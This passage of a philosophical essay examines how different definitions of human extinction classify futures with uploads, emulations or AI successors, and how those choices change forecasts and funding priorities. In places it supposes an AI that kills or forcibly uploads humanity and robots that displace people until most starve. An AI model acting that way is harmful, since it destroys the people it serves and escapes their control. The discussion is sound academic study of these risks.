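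Ord reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He counts any new moral agents we give rise to as part of humanity. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, pairs this with a remark by the philosopher Hilary Greaves that it would not in itself be concerning if our successors evolved so far that biologists classed them as a new species.

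Ord's clause excludes ethical aliens, because we did not give rise to them, but includes emulations that can recognise moral reasons and act on them. It sets no condition on how the new agents treat the old ones. An AI that understood why it shouldn't kill everyone, and did so anyway, might therefore count as humanity on this wording. Ord doesn't welcome such an outcome. He lists AI among the main threats to humanity, and he could say that an AI like that had destroyed our potential.

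Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* treats human extinction as a useful concept that covers too few of the cases that worry people. Sauchelli quotes one alternative, which defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Working out how much has been lost under this definition still requires knowing who belongs to humanity.

Sauchelli argues that writers on risk can't choose these definitions independently of their views about what a person is. On one definition that might seem to suit most of them, "we" are *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organisms properly related to us. This would include descendants who had evolved into another species but could still read our books, but it would exclude uploads. Anyone who expects to survive as an upload must therefore either reject the definition or say that humanity could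 go extinct while everyone in it lived on.

Sauchelli imagines the environment deteriorating so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their nervous systems, or the upper parts of their brains, with artificial parts. Later they may return to ordinary bodies. An animalist who thinks that we are whole organisms must say that we went extinct when our bodies were replaced. Sauchelli suspects that many writers on existential risk would disagree, and that they would do better to adopt a psychological theory of what we are.

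If people survive only as long as their memories connect them to their past, an event that wiped everyone's memory could end all of us while leaving our bodies alive. This is a practical danger for emulations, because an operator who restored the whole population from copies made thirty years earlier would erase those years from everyone's life, and nobody would remember that anything had been lost.

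Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes us who we are, and so doubts that any of today's AI systems could be one of us. This view is compatible with treating AI well, since many animals deserve moral concern without belonging to humanity. The same could be true of emulations that feel something but are not the people they remember being.

### The objection that broad definitions hide a loss

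The philosopher Émile Torres objects to nearly all of these broader definitions. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres 2025), an article for Tech Policy Press, opens with an interview in which a journalist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for a long time and said yes, but that answer was misleading on its own, because he then described his hope that technology would transform people into immortal beings quite different from us.

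Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who promises to prevent "human extinction" may mean only final extinction. If uploads or AIs took over next year and every biological human died, that person could say that human extinction hadn't happened. Torres calls this a linguistic trick, and calls the plan to replace biological people with uploads or AI built from scratch "digital eugenics".

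The charge of trickery is unfair to the academic literature. Bostrom put "Earth-originating intelligent life" into his definition in 2002, Ord says plainly whom he means to include, and MacAskill spelled out his categories because he expected people to misread the word. The charge is fairer when people use the word without its definition, as they do in speeches, interviews and appeals for money. The debate week is good evidence for Torres on this point. Voters on a specialist forum could not agree on what they were voting about even with the definition printed beside the question, so newspaper readers are unlikely to agree on what the word means without it.

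Torres (2025) observes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that two people may both say we should avoid human extinction when one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, use "human" for our species and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres notes that if an AI qualified as such a descendant and killed everyone else, the killing would be more like a genocide than the murder of humanity, because "humanity" would still exist.

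Torres also argues, in an article for Tech Policy Press, that nobody can upload themselves, because uploaded minds can be duplicated and selves can't. This version of the copy objection concerns individuals, not their lineage, so it is a better reason to call mass uploading a mass death than to call it an extinction.

The paper on superintelligence also sorts people by what they think is bad about extinction, which affects how much the dispute over emulations matters to them. People who hold what Torres calls equivalence views think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in getting there, and Torres broadly agrees. To judge a move to emulations, they need to know how many people the scans killed, who objected and how much anyone suffered, but not whether the emulations are humanity.

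Holders of further-loss views think the state of being extinct is an additional loss. Parfit, the best-known example, argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He reasoned that killing the last one per cent would also end all future civilisation. If conscious emulations carry civilisation on, though, much less is lost when the last biological human dies.

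Many of the other losses on Torres's list would be smaller in the same way. Emulations could look after great paintings that would otherwise decay in empty museums, and finish the science that humanity left incomplete. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote that if humanity vanished, everyone who had ever lived would die a second death, because nobody would remember them. Emulations would remember them in detail. A further-loss theorist could still mourn the species for its own sake, as someone might mourn a species of whale, but would need to say what was lost that the emulations had not kept.

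### Counting deaths and counting heads

Other researchers define extinction by population size. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to estimate various dangers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Under that definition, humanity could be extinct with a few people still alive, but it is unclear whether uploads would count towards the population.

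The threshold would considerably change the date of a peaceful extinction. In the fastest decline calculated earlier, 2 per cent of the remaining biological humans upload each year and each generation is a third the size of the last. The biological population would drop below 5,000 after about 250 years. On the same smooth curve, which is a crude guide for such small numbers, the last person would die or upload after about 400 years. For the roughly 150 years in between, humanity would be extinct under the tournament's definition, if it excludes uploads, but not under Metaculus's.

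Tournament participants also estimated the risk of catastrophes, defined as events in which more than a tenth of humans die within five years. If 2.1 per cent of people chose destructive uploading every year, more than a tenth of humanity would be uploaded in five years. This would be one of the worst catastrophes in history on Olson's view of the scans, but on Parfit's view nothing very bad need have happened. To classify this case, the organisers would have to choose between these views, or at least define death.

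Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, cover only events in which all or almost all humans are killed. Their five categories are killings intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals and by AI itself, and killings that nobody intended. They don't discuss uploading, and they leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they consider killing more sudden and therefore more urgent to prevent, though they apologise in case this is a moral failing.

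Critch and Tsimerman's scheme would therefore not cover a world in which people uploaded willingly, unless each scan counts as a killing. Forced scanning by an AI would count as killing by AI if the scans were fatal. Their unintended case resembles a fear about emulations, though the successors are robots. The robots win legal rights, earn most of the money and outnumber human voters. Solar panels then replace farms because they pay better, and most people starve. Some characters believe the robots are sentient, but the result counts as omnicide in the taxonomy whether or not they are right.

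The betting question *If humanity survives to 2100* asks what experts will eventually consider the right 2023 estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction or something worse before 2075. Its definition of "humanity" includes non-biological successors that biological humans "voluntarily turned into", which covers people who chose to upload but not people whom an AI uploaded by force. Greenblatt's consent rule is less strict because it also counts people who would accept their uploading on reflection.

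However, the word "voluntarily" is not enough to determine which uploads count as humanity. If half of humanity uploaded by choice and an AI scanned the rest by force, the definition would presumably count only the volunteers, even though both groups would run in the same data centre and have equally good memories of being human.

### Five futures under ten definitions

The table assumes that no biological humans are left and that the remaining minds are conscious. "Open" means the wording doesn't settle the case.

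| Definition | Everyone agreed to upload | An AI uploaded everyone by force | Copies of 1,000 originals | Heavily edited workers | Brain-derived AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: biological humans | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Finneron-Burns: human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Forecasting tournament: fewer than 5,000 humans | Open | Open | Open | Open | Extinct |
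| Critch and Tsimerman: almost everyone killed | Open | Omnicide if scans kill | Open | Open | Open |
| Betting question: voluntary successors | Survives | Extinct | Survives if the originals agreed | Open | Extinct |
| Greenblatt: consent or acceptance on reflection | Survives | Almost certainly survives | Survives if any original agreed | Depends on consent to the edits | Depends on how people ended |
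| MacAskill: human lineage, including uploads | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Extinct |
| Debate week: Earth-originating intelligent life | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Ord: humans and new moral agents we give rise to | Survives | Survives | Survives | Open | Survives if they are moral agents |
| Bostrom in 2002: potential of intelligent life | No catastrophe if it flourishes | Depends on what follows | Perhaps a shriek | Probably a whimper | Open |

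The edited workers arguably count as humanity in MacAskill's row, because his list includes uploads and post-humans and sets no limit on how much anyone may alter them. Whether they count in Ord's row depends on how far the editing went. Ruth without tiredness is plainly a moral agent, but the system of modules that replaced her probably isn't.

The two columns for uploading everyone differ in at most four rows, and the betting question is the only row where one column counts as survival and the other as extinction. Most of these definitions depend on who is left, so two worlds that contain the same minds are classified the same way, however those minds got there.

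Bostrom's row lists the case of a thousand originals as "perhaps" because a civilisation of copies might explore only a narrow range of what is possible. That would depend on what the copies did, particularly whether they raised children. The row gives no verdict on brain-derived AI because he would want to know what such minds valued and whether they flourished.

### The same events and different probabilities

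Suppose two forecasters have discussed the year 2150 at length and agree about everything that might happen. They settle on these probabilities, which are invented:

| Who is left in 2150 | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least one biological human | 90 per cent |
| Only people who chose to upload | 2 per cent |
| Only people whom an AI uploaded by force | 2 per cent |
| Only conscious AI that is not an emulation of anyone | 3 per cent |
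| Only AI that feels nothing | 2 per cent |
| Nobody and nothing intelligent | 1 per cent |

A reporter asks both forecasters for their chance of human extinction by that date. The one who uses Metaculus's definition says 10 per cent, and the other says 1 per cent if she uses the footnote from the debate week and accepts that unfeeling AI is intelligent life. The figure would be 6 per cent under MacAskill's lineage definition, 8 under the rule about voluntary successors, and 3 under the organiser's proposed repair. The reporter would probably write that experts disagree by a factor of ten, although the two forecasters agree on how likely each event is.

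Published estimates have the same problem. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, while forecasters on Metaculus say 1 per cent. Bostrom's figure has no time limit and includes what he called crunches, shrieks and whimpers, some of which would leave billions of biological humans alive. He may well be more pessimistic than the forecasters, but comparing the two figures doesn't show by how much.

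During the debate week, one participant put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth would go extinct this century at much less than 1 per cent, partly because they counted surviving AI as intelligent life. Another, who expects uncontrolled AI to destroy the biosphere, put it at about 90 per cent. The two disagree about what is likely to happen, but they would also classify the same outcome differently, because the second participant doubts that such an AI would count as life or matter morally.

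Uploads hardly affect extinction forecasts for 2100, because a human emulation is probably decades away and biological people would be very unlikely to disappear by choice so soon afterwards. Other kinds of AI account for larger differences between forecasts. For dates several centuries away, a forecast could depend mostly on whether uploads count as survivors.

How extinction is defined also affects what people who want to prevent it should fund. Torres reports estimates that a human population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to avoid dying out for lack of genetic diversity. A charity that took Metaculus's rules literally could protect a remote settlement of that size with good doctors and a treaty, and humanity would not count as extinct for as long as the settlement lasted, whatever happened to everyone else. Bostrom would regard the settlement as almost irrelevant. Someone who is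 unsure whether emulations are conscious might value it more than either the charity or Bostrom would, because it would preserve some people who certainly are.

### What the public thinks

Most of these definitions come from a small group of philosophers and forecasters, and nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the public whether replacement by uploads would be extinction. The closest surveys cover either extinction in which nothing replaces humans, or digital minds with no mention of extinction.

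Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Respondents thought that human extinction should be prevented, but they did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone and left enough survivors to recover. This puts them closer to Torres than to Parfit. More of them saw extinction as uniquely bad when the species was an animal, or when the extinction did less direct harm to people. People seem to notice the loss of the species itself more when there are fewer deaths to consider. They might react the same way if everyone uploaded peacefully.

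*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a nationally representative survey of American adults in which 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023. This suggests that many people would not welcome digital successors of any kind. It is weak evidence about emulations, because someone who would ban a sentient chatbot might feel differently about an upload of their own mother.

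A proper survey would have to avoid the problem that affected the debate week. Many people would probably say that humanity still existed in 2150 if the survey said everyone had moved into computers, and many would probably say that it was gone if the survey said the last human being had died and ten billion computer models remained. The researchers could show each description to half the sample and use the gap between the answers to measure the effect of the wording.
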